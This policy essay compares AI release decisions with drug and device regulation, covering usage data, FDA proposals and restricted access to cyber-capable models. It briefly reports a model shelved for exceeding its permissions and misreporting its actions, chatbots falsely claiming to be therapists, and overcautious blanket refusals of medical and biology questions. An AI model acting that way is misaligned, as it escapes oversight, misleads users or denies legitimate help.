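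Regulators in other industries have set numerical limits on risk. Under FAA guidance for large airliners, any single kind of failure that would destroy the aircraft should be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industrial site should not expose a worker to more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of death each year, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. Below the British limits, a company must still reduce the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

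The British limits take account of who benefits from a risk and who chose it, which is hard to determine for general-purpose AI. But they can't be applied directly to AI. If the 1 in 10,000 limit applied to every person on Earth, it would allow about 800,000 expected deaths a year, or a yearly 1 in 10,000 chance of an event that kills everyone. A single AI disaster might reach every country at once, whereas a factory endangers its neighbours, so a limit for AI would have to cover total harm as well as the risk to each person.

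Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered how to write such limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). For example, a limit might be that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack of a given size by more than a set number of percentage points. They think this is the most principled approach, but that current risk estimates are too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They recommend relying mainly on capability limits, such as how well a model may perform at hacking, and using risk limits to help set them. They think setting a risk limit involves deciding how to balance harm and benefit, and that regulators are the most legitimate people to decide this.

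Under this approach, a public body considers the benefits of AI once, when it decides how much risk society should accept from AI in general, and not again for each model. This removes the temptation for companies to exaggerate their models' benefits, but a model with unusual value for dying patients gets no special treatment.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, mostly follows the ceiling approach. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with EU law. For each major danger, a signatory defines levels of risk, mainly by what the model can do, and explains which levels are acceptable. It adds a safety margin and may release the model only if the risks are acceptable. Companies may also use the model's tendencies, estimates of risk and other suitable measures to define the levels, but the code does not name benefit to users as a criterion.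 The weakness of the code is that each company decides how strict its own ceiling is.

Developers' own policies are similar. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can release a model with a "high" level of dangerous capability only if safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI set no looser test for models that meet a more serious need. Meta said in its February 2025 framework that it considers benefits as well as risks, but it still ruled out releasing a model it rated as high risk.

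A recent decision suggests that companies don't always put a model's benefits first either. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing. According to IT之家, Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said the model had become better at sustained, difficult tasks but fell short in staying within its permissions and reporting what it had done. Users would presumably have gained from the improvement.

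Some companies do change how much risk they accept, but in response to other companies' models rather than a patient's need. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by saying that its safeguards made the risk comparable to that of models already on the market. The FDA similarly compares a new opioid with existing ones. But with this approach, the accepted risk depends on the least careful company.

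Experts who disagree about the chance of a disaster will also disagree about whether a model is below a ceiling on risk. A limit on capability is easier to check, but somebody still has to guess how much risk a given level of capability creates.

A regulator can still consider need under a ceiling on risk, however. If releasing a model to everyone would exceed the limit but releasing it to 1,000 screened users would not, the regulator could allow the smaller release and give access to the people with the most to gain. Severity would then determine who gets access, without changing the limit on danger to everyone else.

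## General-purpose chatbots used for grave needs and trivial ones

A regulator who wants to give a model to the people with the most to gain has to know what people use it for. Researchers can now estimate how many conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, are about health or work, but not yet how many involve a serious need.

### What people use ChatGPT for

The newest large study is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, published in October 2026. A panel of 73,852 US residents agreed to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. The published figures cover 65,689 adults and 3.4 million conversations. A language model assigned each conversation a main subject from a list of 28, based on what the person wrote.

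Health was the most common subject, ahead of work and making images. About half the panel (49%) had at least one conversation mainly or partly about health. Health's share of conversations peaked around 5 or 6 in the morning, when most clinics are closed.

OpenAI studied 1.5 million conversations in 2025, together with the Harvard economist David Deming. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts work at about 30% of use. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* and United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* give more of the shares from that study. Here are the main figures from both:

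| Use | Share | Unit and period |
|---|---|---|
| Health as the main subject | 10.2% | Conversations, 2025–26 |
| Any health content, including emotional support | 22% | Conversations, 2025–26 |
| Emotional support (a fifth of the 22%) | about 4% | Conversations, 2025–26 |
| Relationships and personal reflection | under 2% | Messages, 2025 |
| Work | about 30% | Messages, 2025 |
| Tutoring | about 10% | Messages, 2025 |
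| Programming | 4.2% | Messages, 2025 |

The two studies' figures for work differ mainly because they count different things. OpenAI asked whether a message was for work, while the Rutgers researchers asked what a conversation was about. If a nurse looks up a drug during a shift, that counts as work in the first study and health in the second. Different definitions could also explain the gap between 2% and 4% for emotional matters, so the gap doesn't show that people have begun to confide in ChatGPT more.

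Neither sample covers everyone. The Rutgers panel consists of volunteers, and people with embarrassing conversations may have chosen not to take part. OpenAI says its regularly updated usage figures, *Signals individual data* (2026), exclude company accounts and its coding tool, so they probably understate business and technical use.

A regulator would have more trouble with the categories themselves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, observes that OpenAI's category "Seeking Information" covers anything from interpreting symptoms to celebrity trivia. Sorting by subject doesn't solve this, because a health question may be about chest pain or vitamins. Politics, government and law came up in 7.8% of the Rutgers conversations, and more than half of these concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal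 situation, which can matter as much as an illness.

Companion use of ChatGPT also includes both serious and playful conversations. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the most common topics among people who treated ChatGPT as a companion were role-play (43.3%) and mental health (24.3%).

Surveys suggest that people in greater need are more likely to turn to chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI (AI that produces text or images) have sought help from it with their mental health, compared with almost half of those in severe psychological distress. KFF's US poll, *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), found that most people who had asked a chatbot about health wanted quick advice, but some had trouble affording or getting care. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of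 AI for Health Information Jumps* found slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. The drug rule favours these people because they have serious needs and poor alternatives, but it requires evidence that the product helps them.

### Whether chatbots help the people who use them

Nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, according to the Pew Research Center study *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026). But a person can find bad advice helpful, especially if it is reassuring. Americans are more pessimistic about other people's use. More of them think chatbots hurt than help people who seek social and mental health support, according to *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026).

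*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, in a trial of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, while the others stayed on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell more than twice as much in the Therabot group.

This is encouraging, but attention or the expectation of getting better may explain some of the improvement. Companies usually test digital mental health products against a sham version because so many people improve on a placebo, according to FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The Therabot researchers had trained their chatbot for this purpose and watched for signs of danger. The result may not apply to people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot,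 because they have neither protection.

Two trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had opposite results. In Sierra Leone, eight weeks of teacher-led work with a tutor based on Google's Gemini raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, according to Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*. Liu and colleagues found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* that access to an AI tutor at a US university lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with other sections of the same course. If scores follow a bell curve, the first effect would move an average student up to about the 60th percentile, and the second would move the same student down to about the 36th.

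Comparing the two trials can't show that AI tutors help where teachers are scarce and do harm where teachers are plentiful, though that pattern would fit the drug rule. The students differed in age and country. As far as the reports make clear, a teacher led the sessions in only one trial. One trial measured test scores and the other measured grades. Any of these differences could explain why the results differed. In Sierra Leone, the stronger students also gained the most, which would be unexpected if benefit simply followed need.

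### Adding up grave and trivial uses

Even a regulator that knew the benefit of every use would still have to decide whether to judge the uses together or separately. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users. Twenty have a grave need and gain 50 units of well-being each, while the other 980 have trivial needs and gain 0.1 units each. Each user also faces an expected harm of 0.5 units from wrong or manipulative answers.

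| Who gets access | Gain to users | Harm to users | Harm to outsiders | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,098 | 500 | 0 | +598 |
| Grave needs only | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | +990 |
| Trivial needs only | 98 | 490 | 0 | −392 |
| Everyone, with outsiders counted | 1,098 | 500 | 700 | −102 |
| Grave needs only, with outsiders counted | 1,000 | 10 | 700 | +290 |

The product as a whole passes in the first row because its total, +598, is well above zero. But that total includes a loss of 392 among people who use it for trivial things. A drug regulator would respond by narrowing the approved uses.

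The last two rows add an expected harm of 700 to people who don't use the chatbot, which corresponds to E in the inequality for release. This harm stays at 700 even if there are few users, as it might if a single thief could steal the model and misuse it. General release now does more harm than good, but release to only the 20 people in grave need is still worthwhile.

That result depends on accurate data about how many users have grave needs. If 23 users in 1,000 had one, instead of 20, general release would net about +48. The decision therefore changes somewhere between 2.0% and 2.3% of users, a difference no existing usage study could detect. The Rutgers researchers can't say whether 2% or 15% of conversations are serious.

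Restricted release also needs good screening. Each person in grave need adds 49.5 after subtracting their own risk, so the regulator must admit at least 15 of the 20 to outweigh the 700. If the application form deters half of them, restricted release nets −205, which is worse than letting everyone in. Each trivial user admitted by mistake lowers the total by only 0.4. A strict screen is therefore the wrong choice here unless it also keeps out people who intend harm.

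The result also depends on the assumption that every user faces the same risk. Someone who asks for a birthday poem is probably in less danger than someone who asks about chest pain. If people with trivial requests face a harm of 0.05 instead of 0.5, they gain 49 in total, and general release nets +339, compared with +290 for restricted release. Trivial uses are a reason to restrict a chatbot only if they harm the people involved or increase the danger for everyone else.

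Many people also belong to both groups, and no rule about who gets access can separate one person's grave requests from their trivial ones.

### Medical devices and wellness products

The FDA distinguishes products by their intended use. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. Software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease is not a device. The FDA also chooses not to regulate some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day" when they feel anxious.

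Officials judge what a product is for by how the company describes, designs and distributes it. So an app marketed as a treatment for depression is a device, while a very similar app marketed as a way to unwind may be a wellness product. The FDA admits that users may not know the difference. Companies offer tens of thousands of apps to monitor or support mental health, but by November 2025 the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices. None used AI, although the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices for other purposes.

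A single product can have both medical and wellness uses. In 2024, the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give users personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the feature did not require an FDA submission.

General-purpose chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's authority because, as *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains, developers of the underlying models don't generally intend them as medical devices. A company therefore has to prove that its chatbot works if it sells it to treat depression, but doesn't have to prove anything if it makes no treatment claim, even though general-purpose chatbots talk to far more depressed people. The FDA isn't applying severity-scaled risk tolerance here, because it hasn't assessed the risk or decided that these users'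 needs justify it.

Basing the rule on a company's intention makes some sense, because otherwise the FDA would have to regulate search engines and self-help books. But the rule works best when people mostly use a product as its maker intended, and a fair number of chatbot users don't.

### The November 2025 advisory meeting

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its outside advisers on digital health about AI devices for mental health. The agency gave them an imaginary chatbot and widened its use step by step:

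1. A doctor prescribes the chatbot to an adult who has major depression and refuses to see a therapist.
2. People with a diagnosis of depression can buy it without a prescription.
3. It diagnoses and treats depression in people who have not seen a doctor about their symptoms.
4. It diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness, and some of its users may have no illness at all.
5. Children and adolescents use it.

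The first version resembles a drug. It is meant for a named disease and a defined group of patients, and a trial could measure whether their symptoms improve. The alternative is also clear, since the patient has turned down therapy.

By the fourth version, the device resembles a general-purpose chatbot. Its average user is less ill than in the first version, so a regulator who scales risk to need should accept less risk. But its users now include people with undetected severe illness, who use it without a doctor's involvement. Their need is harder to assess, and mistakes are more dangerous.

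Speakers at the meeting also raised concerns about the chatbots people already use. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA has since added guidance on evidence for digital mental health devices to its list of planned work, but it has also loosened some limits on wellness products.

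### The August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is not guidance, does not address whether the law already allows what it describes, and covers only products that count as devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the agency again leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices.

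The FDA proposes to grade each function of a device on two scales. The first is how independently it acts. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists four levels: giving information, directing the user towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second scale is the harm that follows if someone relies on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies get such devices approved, reports some of the agency's examples:

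| What the software does | Less harm from an error | More harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the user | Hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

The FDA may ask for more evidence for functions that are lower or further to the right in this table. Grading functions this way solves part of the problem with general-purpose products, because the agency can test a device's low-risk and high-risk functions differently.

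Companies couldn't easily get a lower grade by changing a chatbot's wording. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), advice can become more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if the chatbot avoids words like "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference. The FDA also recognises that a conversation can begin with general information and drift into instructions. The agency would count it as harm if a device sent people to hospital unnecessarily or failed to send those who needed to go.

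The FDA is considering assessing chatbots before release much as doctors are assessed. Nobody can test a chatbot on every question, just as examiners don't test a medical student on every patient they might meet. So a company would first test the finished product, rather than the model inside it, on a range of medical knowledge and safety behaviour. It would then confirm the results in real or realistic clinical conditions. For example, it could run the device on real cases without showing its answers to the people treating the patients. Only some devices would need a full clinical study.

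Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* reported that the FDA also asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for more monitoring after release. This resembles accelerated approval for drugs, but in the sentence introducing the idea for AI, the FDA justifies the uncertainty by the monitoring and doesn't require a serious or unmet need. On that basis, a device for mild insomnia could qualify as easily as one for suicidal depression.

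Innolitics has lobbied for this change since 2024. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the software on one group of people, while monitoring continues after the software changes and can catch failures nobody predicted. It also says that the cost of early studies can bankrupt a company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the outcome, but its first argument is sound. With natalizumab, doctors learned which patients were at risk of the brain infection only after the drug had been on sale for years.

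Monitoring works less well when nobody notices the harm. A hospital doctor will report a patient's brain infection, but a person whom a chatbot talks out of seeking help may never link the harm to the chatbot, and may not be alive to complain. Users rarely check answers, at least about politics, where the Rutgers researchers found that people asked for evidence in 0.22% of conversations. The FDA suggests that independent clinicians could review samples of conversations, which would be much better than waiting for complaints. But Kayla Cristales, a lawyer at Haynes Boone, expects the agency to rely heavily on companies to report on their own products.

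The FDA already says in its guidance on benefits and risks that collecting data after release may allow it to authorise a device whose effectiveness is still uncertain. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), it has been reluctant to do so in practice. A pilot called TEMPO goes further by exempting companies from authorisation before release while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

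A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that no generative AI device had FDA authorisation by September 2026. Innolitics says the FDA cleared one in December 2025, a language-model tool made by UpDoc. They may be using different definitions, because Innolitics describes the tool as a conversational interface around a fixed medical protocol. Building a product this way gives a general model something close to an indication.

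### Severity of need and severity of error

Chest pain is in the strict half of the FDA's table because a wrong answer could kill someone. Under the drug rule, the seriousness of chest pain would be a reason for leniency. Both positions make sense because the drug rule is based on severity of need (how badly off a person is without the product), while the table is based on severity of error (how much worse off a wrong answer leaves them).

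Suppose a right answer adds b to a user's well-being, compared with what they would have done otherwise, and a wrong answer takes away h. The chatbot does more good than harm if its error rate is below

b ÷ (b + h)

These numbers are invented:

| User's situation | Gain from a right answer (b) | Harm from a wrong answer (h) | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itchy rash | 1 | 1 | 50% |
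| Chest pain, doctor nearby | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Chest pain, no doctor | 50 | 150 | 25% |

The limit is stricter for chest pain than for the rash, consistent with the FDA's grid, because h rises faster than b. It is looser in the third row than in the second, consistent with the drug rule, because a person with no doctor gains far more from good advice. If b and h had both risen a hundredfold from the first row, the acceptable error rate would have stayed at 50%. But a regulator should still test more carefully, since the loss from a wrong decision about release would be a hundred times as large.

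Lacking a doctor makes a person's need more severe. It also gives them a higher h than a person with a doctor, because nobody is there to catch the mistake. The FDA considers the severity of error in the paper. It may treat functions for patients as riskier than functions for clinicians, since patients may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The grid has no scale for the severity of need.

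The FDA can still consider patients' need in other parts of its process. It weighs benefits against risks before it authorises many devices, and its breakthrough programme speeds up work on devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. A handful of generative AI tools are already in that programme, including some that interpret chest X-rays. So the FDA may use the grid only to set how much evidence a company must produce, and decide later how much risk is acceptable. That would be sensible, though the FDA hasn't yet said how much evidence it would require for each part of the grid.

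The choice of comparison matters more. For many devices, the FDA suggests comparing performance with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". In the invented example, a chatbot that is wrong 15% of the time helps the person with no doctor but harms the person with a doctor nearby. If the median clinician is wrong 10% of the time, the chatbot fails the comparison and neither person gets it. Drug reviewers compare a new drug with the treatments available to patients, and some of these users have none available.

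A company could respond by offering the device only to people without a doctor. It would then need a way to check, and it would be giving a second-rate service to people who are often poor, which a government might find convenient. The drug rule similarly lets patients with no other options take drugs that others would refuse. But those patients usually have a disease with no good treatment anywhere, while people who can't find a doctor have a problem that money could solve.

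### Off-label prescribing

Drugs are also used for purposes that regulators haven't approved. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one indication, American doctors can lawfully prescribe it for another, which is called off-label use. The manufacturer generally can't promote the drug for that purpose.

Off-label prescribing is common. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, and that 73% of this had little or no scientific support. So even in medicine, the label doesn't fully separate the uses a regulator has assessed from those it hasn't. The FDA accepts this partly because doctors sometimes have good reasons to prescribe off-label, such as treating a rare disease that no company will pay to study.

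Asking a general-purpose chatbot about depression resembles taking a drug off-label, in that people with a serious need use a product whose maker doesn't present it as a treatment for that need. But an off-label drug has passed trials for at least one use, which established its common side effects and a safe dose. A doctor also decides whether the patient's need justifies the uncertainty, and may be sued for a careless decision. The chatbot's user makes that decision alone, possibly while very unwell. The comparison therefore gives only weak support for leaving chatbots unregulated.

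In one respect, a chatbot is easier to control than a drug, because it can often detect that a conversation has turned to suicide or chest pain, whereas a drug company can't tell why someone is swallowing a pill. The developer can have the chatbot respond differently then, for example by giving the number of a crisis line or asking more questions. This would apply a stricter standard to the grave use without taking the product away from everyone else, and it would also cover someone who asks for a poem and then describes chest pain.

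A developer that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot refuse every medical question, which protects the company but leaves users who have nowhere else to go without help. The FDA's proposed tests would penalize a medical device for refusing too often as well as for answering when it shouldn't, but no such test applies to chatbots that aren't medical devices.

### The shortage of clinicians and the lack of outcome evidence

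Some doctors think the FDA is already too slow. In RealClearHealth's *The FDA's AI Double-Talk*, Keith Dreyer and James Hillis, physicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, point out that more than 40 million Americans live in rural areas where primary care is scarce. An AI system that renews prescriptions could save them a long trip or half a day's pay. In 2026, Utah began a partnership with Doctronic that lets an AI system help renew prescriptions for chronic conditions.

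Dreyer and Hillis also compare the United States with other countries. One review found that 97% of AI devices for eye care were available in the European Union and only 8% in the United States. Harrison.ai's chest X-ray program can identify 124 findings abroad but is authorised for five in the United States. Dreyer and Hillis have worked with the company, which had asked the FDA for an easier route to market and been turned down.

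The FDA counts 57.8 million American adults with a mental illness, many of whom don't get consistent treatment, and told its advisers that the country has too few mental health providers. If chatbots helped even a small share of these people, the total benefit could be enormous. A long delay in approving chatbots would then harm many people whom nobody could identify. Critics of slow drug approval have long made a similar argument.

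But availability in Europe doesn't show that patients there are better off, and there is very little American evidence on that point. Lunde (2026) examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and looked for trials of each. Only 34 were linked to a registered trial that followed patients forward in time, and only 12 had posted results. Only three (0.2%) had been studied for outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or returning to hospital.

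The other 1,354 devices may still be useful. Many AI devices help specialists read scans, and a company can reasonably show that such a program finds tumours without following every patient for years. A low-to-moderate-risk device can also often reach the market by being as safe and effective as one already on sale. Lunde blames this route, along with financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials in several hospitals. The figure still weakens the claim that the FDA demands too much proof of benefit, because the FDA let these devices through.

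Accepting more uncertainty now in return for evidence later is risky if companies rarely study patients' outcomes once a device is on sale. The FDA would then have to make continued sales depend on the results of such studies, much as it made each dose of natalizumab depend on a checklist.

A clinic that can't see everyone could gather this evidence by giving a randomly chosen half of the people on its waiting list access to a general-purpose chatbot, then comparing how many in each half end up in hospital or attempt suicide. The Therabot trial also used a waiting list. For the access argument, this comparison is more useful than one with a sham treatment because it shows whether a chatbot is better than having no one to talk to, which is the choice many of these people face.

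## Claude Mythos and access limited to those with a strong need

In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations to repair important software. This is probably the closest any AI company has come to matching access to need, and it broadly resembles the restricted programme for natalizumab. But Anthropic mostly chose organisations whose software a great many other people depend on, rather than those that would be worst off without the model.

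### Why Anthropic held the model back

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is good at computer security because it is good at programming. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) ranks such models above all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within a few weeks, Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser and one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

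Someone who finds a software flaw can repair it or use it to break in. Anthropic believed that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to keep attackers from misusing a model that can find such flaws, and it expected other developers to build similar models soon. It therefore tried to give defenders a head start through Project Glasswing.

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, which is often maintained by volunteers. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source groups. In return, partners were to share what they learned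 as far as they could.

In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency reportedly got access too.

### Many flaws found, few repaired

In a progress report on 22 May, Anthropic said it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found about 400 of them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.

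Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws in them as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. The model overrated the severity of real flaws more often than it reported false ones.

Repairs were much slower. Later counts come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and the security company VulnCheck:

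| Date (2026) | Open-source flaws reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, serious flaws only (Anthropic) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| 7 June (Cloud Security Alliance) | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| Five months after launch (VulnCheck) | about 2,500 | 202 | 8% |

The May figure was early, and Anthropic thought it omitted some repairs that developers had made without announcing them. But Anthropic also acknowledged a shortage of people to confirm each flaw, write a repair and test it. Some volunteers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

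These counts leave out the repairs that partners made to their own products, which probably went faster. But the number of flaws found is a weak measure of benefit, because repairing a flaw prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found and used it. Drug trials for MS count relapses, and the equivalent here would be attacks prevented. The closest the May report comes to such an outcome is one bank's use of the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

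In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier thought there was something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Mozilla's experience suggests that it was, although the comparison is between different versions of Firefox. There is stronger evidence that Mythos is better at carrying out attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. That ability was the main reason to restrict the model, so the restriction could be justified even if Schneier is right that Mythos is no better at finding flaws.

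Anthropic warned that a period in which people find flaws quickly and repair them slowly "presents new risks", since attackers may find the same flaws first. However, neither the launch statement nor the May report includes an estimate of how likely a partner was to misuse the model or let someone steal it. Glasswing's partners and everyone else had no figure comparable to the chance of a brain infection that the natalizumab label gives patients.

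### One model sold as two products

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic released a version for everyone on 9 June, less than three months after it had judged that no existing safeguards were good enough. This version, Fable 5, came with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, while the less restricted Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners.

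The arrangement has continued with the versions released in November. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model at the same price. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that safeguards check each request and that many requests about security or biology go to a weaker model. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the version for security teams and life scientists who apply and are approved through separate programmes.

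Limiting access to Mythos partly solves the problem of a product with both grave and trivial uses. Someone who wants a birthday poem can get one, ideally without also getting help breaking into computers, and Anthropic doesn't have to decide whether that person should have access to a model that can do both. Most users lose very little. On a test of scientific tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

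People with serious needs often lose more. Knowledge that helps a researcher design a drug can also help someone design a weapon, so a filter that blocks dangerous subjects will also block some of the most valuable work. When Fable 5 came out, its rerouting of biology, chemistry and security questions caused an immediate backlash among AI researchers, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. For a time Anthropic blocked all professional questions about biology and drug development on Fable, leaving most biologists and chemists with its weaker Opus models while it worked with the US government on a way to give them Mythos.

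During that period, a games designer could use nearly all of the model's ability, but a cancer researcher could not. The drug rule would favour the researcher, but Anthropic had a reason to do the opposite, because a mistake in biology could kill people who had nothing to do with the research. Vetting is meant to give the researcher access without giving it to anyone who claims to be one.

### What applicants have to show

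Since October, security workers have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Mythos and other models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the conditions.

The lowest level, Defense Access, covers work such as analysing malicious software and responding to attacks. Individuals can apply with a government identity document and a description of their work, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Applicants need professional credentials or evidence of earlier work. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and aircraft software, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

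OpenAI has a similar scheme called Daybreak. OpenAI offers two levels, Blue and Red, and requires another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised for security:

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General use, without vetting | Fable 5.2, which sends many security and biology questions to weaker models | GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards |
| Defensive security work | Defense Access, for individuals and organisations; includes Mythos 5.2 | Daybreak Blue, for individuals and organisations; fewer refusals on some models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
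| Authorised test attacks | Red Team Access, for organisations; up to 75 users | Daybreak Red, for organisations; includes GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| Highest level | Specialized Access, for organisations; up to 25 users | GPT-6 Cyber, for Daybreak Red organisations with separate approval |

In April OpenAI presented its approach as the more open one. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Glasswing began, the company wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It promised clear, objective criteria and access for thousands of individuals. By November the positions had partly reversed. An independent researcher can apply for Mythos 5.2, while Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved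 customers.

OpenAI's criteria are also less definite than its April post suggested. The company considers identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion is reasonable, but applicants can't easily tell whether they meet it.

### Need, trust or commercial weight

Anthropic could have chosen Glasswing's launch partners for commercial reasons or for public benefit. Most are very large technology companies, and three of them (Amazon, Google and Microsoft) also sell access to Anthropic's models. But these companies also make or run software that billions of people use, so Anthropic would probably have picked many of the same names if it had chosen purely by public benefit. The June expansion into water and healthcare is better evidence that need played a part.

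The present rules mainly select for trustworthiness. Applicants must prove who they are, what they do and how well they protect their accounts. They don't have to be in a worse position than anyone else, and Anthropic doesn't ask most of them whether an ordinary model would do. Only applicants for Specialized Access must list the work they can't do with Red Team Access, a requirement very like the original rule for natalizumab.

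Money also affects who gets access, but compliance is the larger obstacle. Anthropic's programme is closed to users of its free plan, and OpenAI states that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access. Red Team applicants need background checks, company-controlled devices and restrictions on network traffic, which a bank already has but a two-person charity may lack. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that such vetting protects companies with the resources to pass it and leaves independent maintainers of open-source software exposed.

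Both companies have tried to help poorer defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. OpenAI's plan is closer to allocation by need because it starts from those services. Anthropic's credits pay for its own models, though, and many maintainers already have more flaws to fix than they have time for.

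There is also a good argument against giving the model to whoever is worst off. In the drug rule, the benefit goes to the patient. In Glasswing, most of it goes to people who use the partner's software, so the applicant's own hardship is a poor guide to how much good access would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that full access for any one organisation costs outsiders 50,000 days of healthy life in expectation, through misuse or theft. Limited access costs them 5,000 days but gives half the benefit:

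| Applicant | Benefit of full access | Net, full access | Net, limited access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maker: 100 million users gain 0.001 days each | 100,000 | +50,000 | +45,000 |
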